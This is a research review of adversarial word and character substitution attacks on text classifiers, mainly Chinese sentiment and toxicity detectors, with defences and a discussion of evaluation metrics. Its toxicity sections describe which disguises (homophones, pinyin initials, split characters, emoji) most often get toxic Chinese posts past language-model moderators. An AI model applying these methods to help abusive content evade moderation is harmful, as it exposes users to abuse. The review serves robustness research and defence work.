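PGAS lowered accuracy more than WordHandling, CWordAttacker and two adapted English attacks did in all 33 combinations of classifier and dataset. Accuracy fell under PGAS by 18 to 27 points on hotel reviews, 12 to 29 on Weibo posts and 17 to 25 on product reviews.

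Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe PGAS as a black-box attack and say it has the advantage of changing no characters. But a classifier that accepts plain text would then receive the original text and give it the original label. PGAS can work only if the attacker can specify which reading the classifier uses or alter the classifier's internal vectors. The PGAS results therefore aren't comparable with those of attacks that submit edited text.

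*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word or character and runs them through BERT. Because BERT's vectors depend on context, different senses of a word form separate clusters. The attack takes candidate replacements from the cluster around the original word, and can also use synonyms and characters that look or sound similar.

It then uses the victim's gradients to choose among the candidates, which makes it a white-box attack. In what Wang, Xu and colleagues call the black-box setting, they use a transfer attack, in which they train a copy to imitate the victim, attack the copy with gradients, and try the resulting texts on the victim.

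SemAttack succeeded much more often in the white-box setting than in the transfer setting. On news items in 14 topics, it changed a Chinese BERT classifier's predictions 99.0% of the time in the white-box setting and 58.6% in the transfer setting, with perturbation rates of 15.1% and 16.4%. On financial texts from WeChat, a messaging app, the success rates were 98.7% and 54.5%. Neither Chinese dataset involves sentiment. In the transfer setting, synonyms alone succeeded on 8.4% of the news items, while clusters alone succeeded on 55.9%.

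### English attacks adapted to Chinese

Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, tested each kind of replacement separately, using the same search against the same BERT classifier, which labels shopping reviews with 89.8% accuracy. They attacked 500 reviews with each method. Their attack segments the text, ranks the words by replacing each with an "unknown word" token, and changes them in that order.

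Candidate replacements come from four sources, two of them borrowed from English attacks. The first is HowNet, from which the attack takes the five words closest in meaning. The second is a masked language model. Chinese BERT models usually predict one character at a time, so Liu, Cai and Qi used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that can predict a word of several characters. The other two sources are homophones and characters of similar shape. A composite attack tries all four.

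An optional filter rejects any text with a similarity score below 0.9. Four volunteers rated 30 edited texts per method that had passed this filter, scoring them from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well the original label still fitted.

| Replacement | Success, no filter | Success, filter | Perturbation rate, filter | Label still fits | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.2% | 56.5% | 28.0% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
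| Masked language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 28.7% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Homophone | 74.1% | 49.6% | 38.2% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Similar shape | 43.2% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Composite | 96.0% | 87.5% | 31.7% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

The volunteers rated homophones best on both questions, even though the homophone attack changed the largest share of the text. They rated HowNet replacements worst, but ranking the attacks by perturbation rate alone would have put these least readable texts first, because the HowNet attack changed the smallest share.

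The HowNet examples suggest why. In a complaint about a screen, the attack replaced 糟糕 ("terrible") with 下乘, a bookish word for "inferior", and BERT's label changed from negative (95% confidence) to positive (85%). In another example, it replaced 失望 ("disappointing") with 万念俱灰, an idiom for utter despair. Liu, Cai and Qi explain that the classifier usually withstands common synonyms, so the attack succeeds mainly with distant and unusual ones.

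Some replacements from a masked language model change the facts in a text. In one hotel review, the attack changed 没有Wi-Fi ("no Wi-Fi") to 使用Wi-Fi ("use Wi-Fi"). This removed one of the guest's complaints, so the label's change from negative to positive may be partly justified.

The filter also seems to be stricter on homophones than people are. It lowered the success rates of the homophone and HowNet attacks by about 25 points each, but lowered the masked language model attack's by only 6. This is probably because the sentence encoder represents a homophone by its own meaning, while a reader recognizes the intended word from the sound.

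Replacing a single character is sometimes enough to change a Chinese sentiment classifier's prediction. Replacing 不 ("not") with a character that looks or sounds similar often turns a negative prediction positive. For example, one review begins 不好 ("not good") and goes on to complain about a pungent smell and slow delivery. A homophone attack changed 不好 to 部好, literally "department good", and made one change in the description of the smell. This removed the negation but left 好 ("good"), and BERT's prediction went from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 89%.

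Homophones did even better on news items in seven topics, where they changed a RoBERTa classifier's prediction 86.2% of the time, compared with 75–76% for HowNet and the masked language model. The filter made almost no difference on the news items. The volunteers again found that homophones best preserved the label, but they rated the masked language model's texts as more fluent.

### One code for sound and shape

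In *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) look for replacements that resemble the original in both sound and shape, because a character can be close in one and completely different in the other. Their attack, ISSC, gives each character an 11-place code for its initial sound, final sound, tone, layout, corner strokes and number of strokes. For example, 骛 and 鹜 are both pronounced wù and have the same upper half, and their codes differ only in the last place. The attack compares codes by the longest stretch they have in common and takes the closest words as candidates.

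ISSC searches with a population of 40 edited texts, much as the genetic attack on English does, but it penalises texts that resemble many others in the population:

fitness = 1 − confidence in the correct label − 0.5 × crowding

A text's crowding is the share of the population that differs from it in at most three words. Suppose two texts both lower the confidence to 0.40. If 30 of the population's 40 texts are within three words of the first, its fitness is 0.60 − 0.375 = 0.225. If four are within three words of the second, its fitness is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the attack ranks the second higher.

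The attack runs for up to 30 rounds. In each round, it makes five new versions of each text in the fitter half, usually with one more random change, and keeps the best. In the other half, each word has a 50% chance of being replaced by the corresponding word in the best text found so far.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on three sets of reviews. The texts average 108 characters in the standard sentiment dataset ChnSentiCorp, 139 in the hotel reviews from the travel site Ctrip, and 43 in the product reviews from the retailer JD.com. These results are for BERT, and the brackets show the share of characters changed. The query counts are averages over all the datasets in the study.

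| Attack | Queries | ChnSentiCorp | Ctrip | JD.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 76 | 56.9% (22.0%) | 90.3% (13.4%) | 30.9% (34.2%) |
| Liu, Cai and Qi's attack | 164 | 92.5% (22.1%) | 97.0% (9.9%) | 92.7% (37.4%) |
| Argot | 221 | 90.4% (19.4%) | 96.8% (9.6%) | 96.2% (27.1%) |
| Particle swarm | 2,931 | 94.2% (30.7%) | 91.3% (19.6%) | 87.4% (52.2%) |
| Genetic | 3,371 | 64.0% (26.4%) | 79.3% (16.6%) | 68.7% (42.7%) |
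| ISSC | 3,707 | 96.2% (13.4%) | 97.0% (7.0%) | 97.1% (26.7%) |

ISSC has the lowest perturbation rate on all three datasets and the highest success rate, though it ties for the highest on Ctrip. It still changes a lot of text, on average about 14 characters in a ChnSentiCorp text, 10 in a hotel review and 11 in a product review, which is more than a quarter of the product review.

ISSC's lead over Argot seems to come from its search, which takes about 17 times as many queries, rather than from its new code. When Wang, Yang and colleagues kept the code but ranked words by deletion, the attack succeeded on 88.3% of ChnSentiCorp texts and changed 23.2% of the characters, slightly worse than Argot on both counts.

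As in English, pre-training forced attacks to make more edits but stopped few of them. On ChnSentiCorp, ISSC succeeded more than 96% of the time against all six victim models. It changed 5.5% of the characters for the LSTM, 6.7% for the convolutional network, 13.4% for BERT and 14.9% for RoBERTa.

The edited texts were less effective against other models. Texts edited with ISSC to attack DistilBERT lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.5% to 80.0%, RoBERTa's from 95.8% to 85.2% and the convolutional network's from 89.8% to 68.7%.

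### The same attack with different results

Three studies have tested Liu, Cai and Qi's attack on BERT, with very different results. On shopping reviews, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time in Liu, Cai and Qi's own filtered test and 92.7% of the time in Wang, Yang and colleagues' test on JD.com. The composite version succeeded 59.1% of the time in Wang, Liu and colleagues' 2025 test.

The number of edits could explain this, except on hotel reviews, because the perturbation rates follow the same order, at 31.7%, 37.4% and 17.5%. On hotel reviews, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time with 9.9% of characters changed in the 2024 test, but 62.3% of the time with a perturbation rate of 15.2% in the 2025 test. The studies used different copies of BERT, and Wang, Yang and colleagues may have left out the similarity filter, since they list only rules against changing stop words and changing the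 same word twice.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran the attack as a baseline for their own, CMAttack. One of CMAttack's methods replaces a character with a homophone and adds the end of the pinyin spelling as a hint to the reader, so 不 (bù) becomes 步u. On shopping reviews, adding the hint to plain homophones raised the success rate against BERT only from 34.1% to 35.3%, but lowered the perturbation rate from 17.5% to 14.5%. Because the hint inserts Latin letters, the edit is no longer a pure substitution, and a reader is sure to notice it.

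The full CMAttack succeeded on 63.7% of shopping reviews and 65.8% of hotel reviews against BERT, with perturbation rates of 16.6% and 15.0%, or about five words in an average shopping review and ten in an average hotel review. ZH-Deceiver, an older attack, had a success rate less than two percentage points lower on both datasets and made slightly fewer edits. People classified 94.0% of CMAttack's shopping reviews correctly, compared with 95.2% of the originals, and rated their fluency at 4.2 on average, compared with 4.7 for the originals.

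### Training a classifier on sound and shape

Giving a classifier the information that 鸡 and 机 sound the same might help it recognise 手鸡 as 手机 (phone). *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds information about similar sounds and shapes to BERT-type models during fine-tuning. It links 7,707 characters in a graph with 109,706 connections, about 33,000 for similar sound and 81,000 for similar shape, with some pairs similar in both. It then converts each character's place in the graph into a vector, so that linked characters have similar vectors. Extra layers combine these vectors with BERT's output before the model predicts a label.

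RoChBert also trains on attacked texts. It runs an attack on the training data and keeps every intermediate version as well as the one that changes the classifier's prediction. An attack that needs five edits therefore yields five training examples instead of one, all with the correct label.

Zhang, Li and colleagues report that RoChBert lowered attack success rates by 59.43% for unlimited attacks and 39.33% for limited ones, while the classifier remained 93.30% accurate on unedited texts. On ChnSentiCorp, BERT's accuracy rose from 95.3% to between 95.6% and 95.9%, depending on the attack that supplied the training texts. But on OCNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.6% to as low as 67.3%.

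The graph probably does not account for most of the gain. ChineseBERT learns sound and shape during pre-training, yet Argot flipped its predictions 77.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% for ordinary BERT. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also added pinyin information to a character-based convolutional network, but this lowered the success rate of Argot's sound edits only from 70.1% to 65.4%. Adding shape information lowered the success rate of its shape edits from 80.1% to 77.7%.

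Training on attacked texts helped more, even without a graph. When Liu, Cai and Qi fine-tuned their classifier on successful attacks from 1,000 training reviews, the filtered composite attack's success rate fell from 87.5% to 60.3%. The success rate of similar-shape replacements fell from 31.0% to 15.7%, the largest relative reduction they report (49.32%). Similar training lowered CMAttack's success rate against BERT from 63.7% to 46.5%.

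### Results that need testing on current models

All the Chinese sentiment results above come from classifiers the size of BERT or smaller. Of these researchers, only Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a large language model, and they did so on news topics instead of sentiment. They entered 100 news texts that had fooled BERT into GPT-4 by hand. ISSC's texts fooled GPT-4 20% of the time, Argot's 17% and Liu, Cai and Qi's 16%. With only 100 texts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

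The low rates don't show how GPT-4 would fare against an attack that queried it directly, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Homophones are the most important replacements to retest. A large language model was probably trained on a lot of mistyped Chinese and may recover the intended word as a human reader would. If so, the replacements that readers find most natural could be among the least effective against current models.

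## How well do toxicity classifiers hold up, in English and in Chinese?

An attack on a toxicity classifier starts from toxic texts that the classifier has caught and tries to get them labelled harmless, since that is the only error that helps someone post abuse. Someone whose toxic comment the classifier already misses has no reason to edit it, as Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*.

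The edited text must also still be toxic to a reader. This condition is harder to meet than in sentiment analysis, where people usually state their opinion several times in a long review. Online comments are short, and often only one or two words make them insulting. An attack replaces those words first. If the replacements are harmless, the whole comment may be harmless too, in which case the classifier is right to change its label.

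### TextBugger and its misspellings

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reported an early test on Wikipedia comments averaging 55 words. Its white-box attack on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, succeeded 92.3% of the time and changed 10.3% of the words.

In the black-box test, TextBugger ranked words by the effect of deleting each one. Its success rates against four commercial services and one open-source classifier ranged from 58% to 82%. The highest rate, 82.1%, was against a commercial service that had classified only 72.4% of the comments correctly before the attack. TextBugger changed 4.0% of the words in that case, or about two in an average comment.

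Most of these changes were character edits. For each word, TextBugger tries four kinds of character edit and one kind of word replacement, then keeps whichever lowers the classifier's confidence most. Against all five classifiers, it chose word replacements least often and lookalike characters most often. Its word replacements could also be trivial, such as changing "no" to "No" in a film review. The 82.1% is therefore weak evidence about word substitution.

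A spell checker also affects the two kinds of edit differently. When Li, Ji and colleagues ran one on the attacked comments, the attack's success rate against the same commercial service fell from 82.1% to 40.3%. But the spell checker reversed fewer than 10% of the word replacements, because most replacements are correctly spelled words.

### Word substitution on its own

In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) tested word substitution separately. One target was a DistilBERT classifier trained on Jigsaw, a large dataset of online comments. The other was a BERT model that classifies tweets as hateful, offensive or neither.

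Their attack ranks and replaces words much as TextFooler does, with similar filters for part of speech and meaning, but an attempt succeeds only if it changes the classifier's label from toxic to harmless.

| Source of replacements | Success, comments | Queries | Words changed | Success, tweets | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 89.6% | 35 | 6.7% | 56.7% | 32 | 17.9% |
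| Counter-fitted vectors, 5 neighbours | 86.0% | 31 | 7.1% | 33.7% | 22 | 23.1% |
| Counter-fitted vectors, 20 neighbours | 96.8% | 42 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 41 | 18.9% |
| Counter-fitted vectors, 50 neighbours | 98.4% | 64 | 6.6% | 70.0% | 81 | 18.2% |
| Masked language model | 93.3% | 40 | 6.6% | 65.2% | 34 | 21.3% |

Near-synonyms alone worked almost as well as near-synonyms combined with character edits, which raised the 20-neighbour attack's success rate only from 96.8% to 99.3% on comments and from 66.7% to 72.2% on tweets. A second comment classifier, which can give several labels at once, was hardly safer. The attack had to remove every toxic label, such as "insult" and "threat", and still succeeded 95.9% of the time with 20 neighbours.

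The success rates leave out toxic texts that the classifiers missed before the attack. The first comment classifier caught about 60% of toxic comments before the 20-neighbour attack and about 2% after it. The tweet classifier caught 97% before and about 32% after. An attacker with full access to the classifier can do even more damage. A white-box substitution attack in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) lowered the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers from 78–86% to below 0.3%.

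The training data may explain why the tweets were harder to flip. Only about 5% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a classifier trained on them probably labels borderline comments harmless. More than 80% of the tweets are offensive or hateful, because they were collected by searching for hate-speech keywords, so a classifier trained on them probably labels borderline tweets offensive or hateful.

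A better search also narrows the gap. With character edits included, beam search flipped 90.1% of the tweets, compared with 72.2% for the greedy attack, but it used 442 queries and the greedy attack used 48.

Bespalov and colleagues list a 10% edit cap among their constraints, but the successful attacks on tweets changed an average of 18% to 23% of the words. The cap can't have applied to all of these attacks, and enforcing it would probably have lowered the success rates.

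Some of the successes are real mistakes by the classifier. When the attack replaced "idiot" in "The village idiot" with a cruder synonym, the toxicity score fell from 92.8% to below 0.1%. Other successes are doubtful. In a tweet that uses a swear word to describe a band's arena tour, counter-fitted vectors changed the swear word to "lousy", and the masked language model changed it to "wild". The "wild" version is no longer offensive, but it still counts as a success. Bespalov and colleagues note that the masked language model also removed the toxicity from two other examples. The rates in the table are therefore upper limits on how often the classifier was wrong.

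### Training on attacked texts

Bespalov and colleagues retrained the classifiers on attacked texts with their correct labels, then attacked them again with combined word and character edits. The attacks' success rate fell from 72.2% to 11.2% on tweets and from 99.3% to 60.3% on comments. On comments, successful attacks had to change 13.0% of the words instead of 6.8%. The retrained models were about as accurate as before on unedited texts.

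Training on five other attacks lowered the success rate on tweets further, to 6.1%. This is only mild evidence that the training protects against unfamiliar attacks, because the five include versions of TextFooler and TextBugger, whose edits closely resemble those in the test. The training also made the classifier worse on unedited tweets, lowering its F1 score from 0.730 to 0.685. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of that label's texts that the classifier finds.

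Li, Ji and colleagues also reported large gains from this kind of training. TextBugger originally succeeded against the LSTM 94.8% of the time, for example, but after retraining, the LSTM misclassified only 11.0% of the adversarial comments. However, they seem to have tested the retrained models on texts made to fool the old ones. A real attacker would make new texts to fool the retrained models, as Bespalov and colleagues did.

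A low attack success rate can also be misleading. No attack could succeed against a classifier that flagged every text as toxic, but the classifier would be useless. Tests of a defence therefore need to report how often it flags harmless texts.

### Chinese texts disguised in advance

The main Chinese tests disguise a set of texts once, using homophones and the other character replacements that work on Chinese reviews, and give the same texts to every model. The results show how well each model classifies disguised text. Because the tests don't search for edits that flip a particular classifier, they probably understate what an attacker could achieve by querying the model and adjusting the edits.

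In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with 2,293 offensive and 2,289 inoffensive sentences from ToxiCN, a dataset of posts from Chinese forums. Where possible, they chose inoffensive sentences that contained words from a list of offensive terms, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting those words. They then made two disguised versions of each sentence, replacing about 30% of the characters with homophones in one and with emoji in the other.

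The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. On a balanced dataset like this one, random guessing scores about 0.5. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.796 on the original sentences, 0.727 with homophones and 0.754 with emoji. Three smaller language models, fine-tuned on another Chinese dataset, scored about 0.69 to 0.70 on the original sentences. Their scores fell by 0.02 to 0.03 with homophones and by 0.04 to 0.06 with emoji.

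These losses are moderate, but the models' original scores were not far above guessing. GPT-4o's was only 0.30 above, and replacing words with homophones cut that margin by almost a quarter.

A plain list of offensive words did far worse, with its score falling from 0.300 to 0.003 after homophone substitutions. The 0.003 can't be a macro F1 score, because a detector that flagged nothing would score about 0.33. It is probably the F1 score for offensive sentences alone.

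Xiao and colleagues also gave the models the pinyin of each sentence, since a homophone sounds like the word it replaces. With Chinese prompts, the pinyin lowered the three smaller models' scores on homophones by about 0.02 to 0.03. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.727 to 0.741, but its score on the original sentences fell from 0.796 to 0.763.

Even the small gain may be noise. When the models received only pinyin, the original and homophone versions should have been identical, and the smaller models did score the same on both, but GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.02 to 0.03.

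### Eight disguises and nine language models

Macro F1 mixes missed toxic texts with false alarms, while an evader cares only about the misses. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, report the detection rate, which is the share of toxic texts that a model flags. They used 2,533 toxic sentences from ToxiCN and had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words, which it did correctly 98.6% of the time. They then disguised those words in eight ways, based on three strategies:

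- Changes to the look of a word use similar-looking characters, split characters or traditional characters.
- Changes based on sound use homophones, full pinyin or only the first letter of each syllable's pinyin.
- Changes based on meaning shuffle the characters or replace them with emoji.

Four native speakers rated the results for readability from 1 to 5, and Yang, Cui and colleagues dropped any text that scored below 3. This left 20,087 texts, in which an average of 28% of the characters had been changed. The detection rates below are for nine language models given a Chinese prompt, and the averages are calculated from the individual results.

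| Disguise | Readability | Average detection rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% | 72–92% |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79% | 60–94% |
| Shuffled characters | 3.8 | 77% | 64–90% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 74% | 58–90% |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 69% | 56–83% |
| Similar shape | 3.7 | 69% | 60–86% |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 57% | 42–79% |
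| Homophones | 4.2 | 51% | 39–68% |

Homophones were among the easiest disguises for people to read and the hardest for the models to detect. GPT-4o caught 81.3% of the undisguised texts but 49.0% of those with homophones. It must have missed at least 39.7% of the texts it had caught undisguised, even though the edits were not chosen to fool it specifically. The models tested often failed to recognize a word from its sound, which readers can do.

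Traditional characters had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4o's detection rate from 81.3% to 93.7%. The meaning was unchanged, so the model may have been reacting partly to the unusual mix of scripts.

The language of the prompt affected detection almost as much as the disguise did. Averaged over all eight disguises, GPT-4o detected 72.6% of the texts with a Chinese prompt and 44.3% with an English translation of it. On undisguised texts, the difference was only four percentage points. All nine models had a higher average detection rate with the Chinese prompt, though for one the difference was less than half a percentage point.

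More recent models still miss many of these disguised texts, but the disguises may not be the main reason. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 missed 58.5% of the disguised texts and 49.7% of undisguised toxic texts from ToxiCN. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 49.5% and 43.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed fewer of the disguised texts (43.5%) than of the undisguised ones (49.4%). All three missed far more undisguised texts than the older models did in the earlier test, so the two studies probably differ in their prompts or samples.

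### Ten examples that made a model flag normal text

Yang, Cui and colleagues tried to improve detection by showing the models a few disguised examples. They tested this on split characters, pinyin initials and emoji.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on ten examples raised its detection rate for split characters from 59.0% to 98.1%. But the share of harmless texts it flagged as toxic also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%. Using 20 or 40 examples didn't lower that share, which was 32.8% and 31.3% respectively. For example, the fine-tuned model flagged a sentence in which the writer admired someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that their own legs would break.

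Harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones on most platforms, so such an increase would produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and all 50 contain split characters. Before fine-tuning, the model would catch about 30 of the toxic comments and flag 26 harmless ones. Afterwards, it would catch 49 toxic comments and flag 291 harmless ones, which is about 14 more false alarms for each additional toxic comment caught.

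Putting ten examples of each disguise in the prompt worked better. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for split characters rose to 87.1%, with a false alarm rate of 4.0%. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate rose from 56.0% to 81.8%, while its false alarm rate hardly changed, from 2.2% to 2.5%.

The models often still didn't understand what they flagged. When people checked the models' explanations, GPT-4o-mini had misread 73% of the texts with split characters, 60% of those with pinyin initials and 30% of those with emoji. For example, it read a split character meaning "monkey" as "dog". These percentages are rough, since they suggest samples of only about 30 texts. Even so, a model that flags a text because it looks disguised will struggle with the harmless slang, abbreviations and emoji that Chinese internet users write every day.

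### Restoring the original words

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to restore disguised words before the text is judged. It uses a list of toxic words and a graph that links characters with the same or a similar sound. For ToxiCloakCN, the list has 387 words and the graph has 3,613 characters.

The method first looks for any string of characters that could be a disguised toxic word. A string matches if it has the same length as a word on the list and each of its characters is linked in the graph to the character in the same position. This finds most disguises but also many innocent words. For example, 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll"), because the graph ignores tones and treats -n and -ng as similar.

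A language model then filters the matches. If X is the text as posted and X′ is the text with the toxic word put back, the method restores the word only if

P(X′) > P(X)

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the whole text. In "the room is clean", putting "troll" in place of "clean" makes the sentence much less probable, so "clean" stays. If several matches pass the test, the method restores the one with the largest gain, then recalculates the others, because each restored word changes the context for the rest.

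The filter makes the method usable by raising the share of its changes that are correct restorations from 9.7% to 90.4%. It also lowers the share of disguised characters that the method restores correctly, from 77.8% to 64.1%. Even with the filter, the method wrongly changed 0.18% of all characters, or about one character in every 18 comments of 30 characters each. These mistakes can put a toxic word into a harmless comment.

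Ma and colleagues also scored whole sentences, where a method had to change every disguised character and no others. On the homophone version of ToxiCloakCN, their method had an F1 score of 74.7%, compared with 47.8% for the best rival, a Chinese spelling corrector, and 27.7% for GPT-4o prompted to correct the text. The improvement of up to 71% they report is relative, based on a rise from 43.8% to 75.0% in the F1 score for restoring individual characters.

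The test favours the new method, however, because the disguised words in ToxiCloakCN come from ToxiCN's list of offensive terms. The method uses a cleaned-up version of that list, which its rivals lacked. Its lead was smaller when three people judged 200 restored texts. They found no remaining disguise in 89.0% of the new method's texts and 77.0% of the spelling corrector's.

Ma and colleagues measured how well the method restores words, but not how well a classifier then classifies the restored text. Perfect restoration could only return a classifier to its performance on the original text. For GPT-4o on ToxiCloakCN, that would raise the macro F1 from 0.727 to 0.796. On the homophones in Yang, Cui and colleagues' benchmark, it could raise the average detection rate from 51% to 86%.

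The method can't restore emoji, split characters or toxic words missing from its list. It also can't help when a comment is toxic without containing a toxic word. Kang and colleagues found that making toxic comments more indirect caused far more misses than disguising their characters did.

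## How is success weighed against the number of edits?

Suppose a victim classifier correctly labels ten texts of 20 words each. Attack A flips eight of them, with 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 edits. Attack B flips three, with one edit each. A paper would report a success rate of 80% and an average perturbation rate of 16.25% for A, and 30% and 5% for B.

Which attack is better depends on how many edits are acceptable:

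| Edit cap | A's success | B's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word (5%) | 20% | 30% |
| 2 words (10%) | 40% | 30% |
| 3 words (15%) | 50% | 30% |
| 4 words (20%) | 60% | 30% |
| 5 words (25%) | 70% | 30% |
| 8 words (40%) | 80% | 30% |

B has the higher success rate with a cap of one word, and A has the higher rate with a cap of two or more. The published success rates and averages aren't enough to work out where the lead changes. Suppose a third attack flips eight texts with 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 edits. It has the same success rate and average as A, but it flips no texts with a cap of two words, so B leads it by 30% to 0% at that cap.

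### The curve, and what an average leaves out

The table gives points on a curve of success against the edit cap. If C is the number of texts the victim originally classified correctly, then

S(k) = (number of texts flipped with at most k edits) / C

The curve never falls, and its final height is the ordinary success rate, S_max. The average number of edits can be worked out from it too:

average edits per success = Σ [1 − S(k) / S_max], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

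Each term is the share of successes that needed more than k edits. For A, the terms are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, which add up to 3.25 edits, or 16.25% of 20 words. Dividing by S_max leaves out the failures, so B's average is the same as if it had flipped all ten texts with one edit each, even though its curve stops at 30%.

This is survivorship bias. The texts an attack fails on are usually the ones that would have needed the most edits, and they are left out of the average. An attack can therefore succeed on more texts but have a worse average perturbation rate. If B also flipped a fourth text, using six edits, its success rate would rise to 40%, but its average perturbation rate would more than double, from 5% to 11.25%.

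Guo and colleagues' results for TextFooler show the same effect in a real test. Against BERT on AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 16.1% of texts with 100 queries, 36.2% with 200 and 55.9% with 300. The average share of words it changed rose from 6.3% to 10.2% and then 14.4%. TextFooler never revises an edit, so more queries shouldn't change how it flips a text it could already flip. The increase has to come from the newly flipped texts. On average, about 13% of the words were changed in texts that needed 100 to 200 queries, and about 22% in those that needed 200 to 300. In a 43-word news item, that is about six edits and nine or ten edits respectively, compared with three for texts flipped within the first 100 queries.

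Yoo and colleagues avoided the bias by comparing edits only on texts that every search method had flipped, which is fair but ignores the harder texts. A median over all texts includes them if failures are counted as needing more edits than any success. This median is 3.5 edits for A, and B has none because it flips fewer than half the texts.

The curve of success against the edit cap keeps the most information, but the number of runs needed to draw it depends on the attack. If an attack adds edits one by one and stops when the label first flips, a single run without a cap gives the whole curve. An attack that starts with too many edits and then repairs the text needs a separate run for each cap, because it might use its queries differently under a different cap.

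### GAversary: more flips with more edits

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present GAversary, a score-based genetic attack, in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It stores each version of a text as a list of positions and replacements. To make a change, it picks a random word that isn't a stop word and looks for replacements whose vectors suit the four words on either side. It keeps the candidate that moves the classifier's scores furthest towards an error. To combine two versions, it copies each of their replacements with a 50% chance.

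They compared it with BAE and with A2T, an attack that ranks words by the victim model's gradients and so isn't strictly black-box. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Victim and dataset | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, MR | A2T | 76.8% | 44.3% | 42% | 13.7% | 16 |
| | BAE | | 27.6% | 64% | 12.9% | 59 |
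| | GAversary | | 5.8% | 92% | 21.4% | 92 |
| BERT, MR | A2T | 84.2% | 59.8% | 29% | 12.0% | 18 |
| | BAE | | 36.5% | 57% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | GAversary | | 19.5% | 77% | 20.7% | 133 |
| WordCNN, AG News | A2T | 91.6% | 82.2% | 10% | 8.5% | 27 |
| | BAE | | 73.9% | 19% | 6.7% | 114 |
| | GAversary | | 56.9% | 38% | 13.1% | 204 |

GAversary has the highest success rate and the highest perturbation rate in every test. Some of its extra edits are probably needed for harder texts, but its design adds others. Its fitness measure depends only on how close a version is to a wrong label, so a version with two edits has no advantage over one with six. The search begins with versions that have up to five edits, and it stops as soon as one of them flips the label. Five edits are 25% of a 20-word sentence, and the average on MR is about four edits. For many of these sentences, GAversary may never have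 tried a version with only one edit.

Singh and colleagues suggest that future work add a penalty for replacements. It would take less work to try putting back each original word after the label flips, as many label-only attacks do. On MR, one pass would add about four queries per text.

It is also unclear which texts the averages cover. The printed formula divides by the whole test set, including texts that no attack flipped. If those texts count as having no changes, the average per success on WordCNN and MR would be about 30% for GAversary and 26% for BAE, a much smaller gap than the one between 21.4% and 12.9%. The averages seem more likely to cover only successes, as is usual, because 30% of a 20-word sentence is six edits, more than the search starts with.

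Neither reading shows which attack would flip more sentences under a 10% cap. That depends on how many of GAversary's successes needed only one or two edits, which could be most of them or none given an average of 21.4%. The results support Singh and colleagues' recommendation to use GAversary for tests that aim to expose as many weaknesses as possible and where fidelity to the text matters less.

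### Choosing between two aims

On WordCNN and MR, BAE flips more texts than A2T and changes fewer words. BAE therefore dominates A2T, meaning that it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Neither BAE nor GAversary dominates the other. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires deciding how many more changed words a higher success rate is worth.

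Chen and colleagues' results for WordCNN on Yelp, with 1,000 queries and a 10% edit cap, give a concrete case. Among these six attacks, three are on the front:

| Attack | Success | Words changed | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 31.4% | 2.4% | Yes |
| LeapAttack | 54.7% | 3.4% | Yes |
| TextHacker | 65.1% | 4.6% | No |
| TextHoaxer | 74.4% | 4.0% | No |
| HQA-Attack | 81.4% | 3.7% | No |
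| OASIS | 85.2% | 3.7% | Yes |

LimeAttack is on the Pareto front because its average is the lowest, but that average covers only the reviews it flipped, which are fewer than a third of the total. OASIS may well flip more reviews than LimeAttack under every cap. Attack B shows how this can happen, because its improved version flips at least as many texts as the original under every cap but doesn't dominate it, since its average is higher. A Pareto front built on averages over successes therefore has the same bias as the averages.

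OASIS uses such a front to decide which attacks to run and in what order. It runs three of its seven label-only attacks in sequence, which allows 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible chains. Each attack in a chain starts again from the original text with whatever queries remain. If an attack's result flips the label and meets the limits on edits and similarity, the chain stops. Otherwise, OASIS discards the result and the next attack begins.

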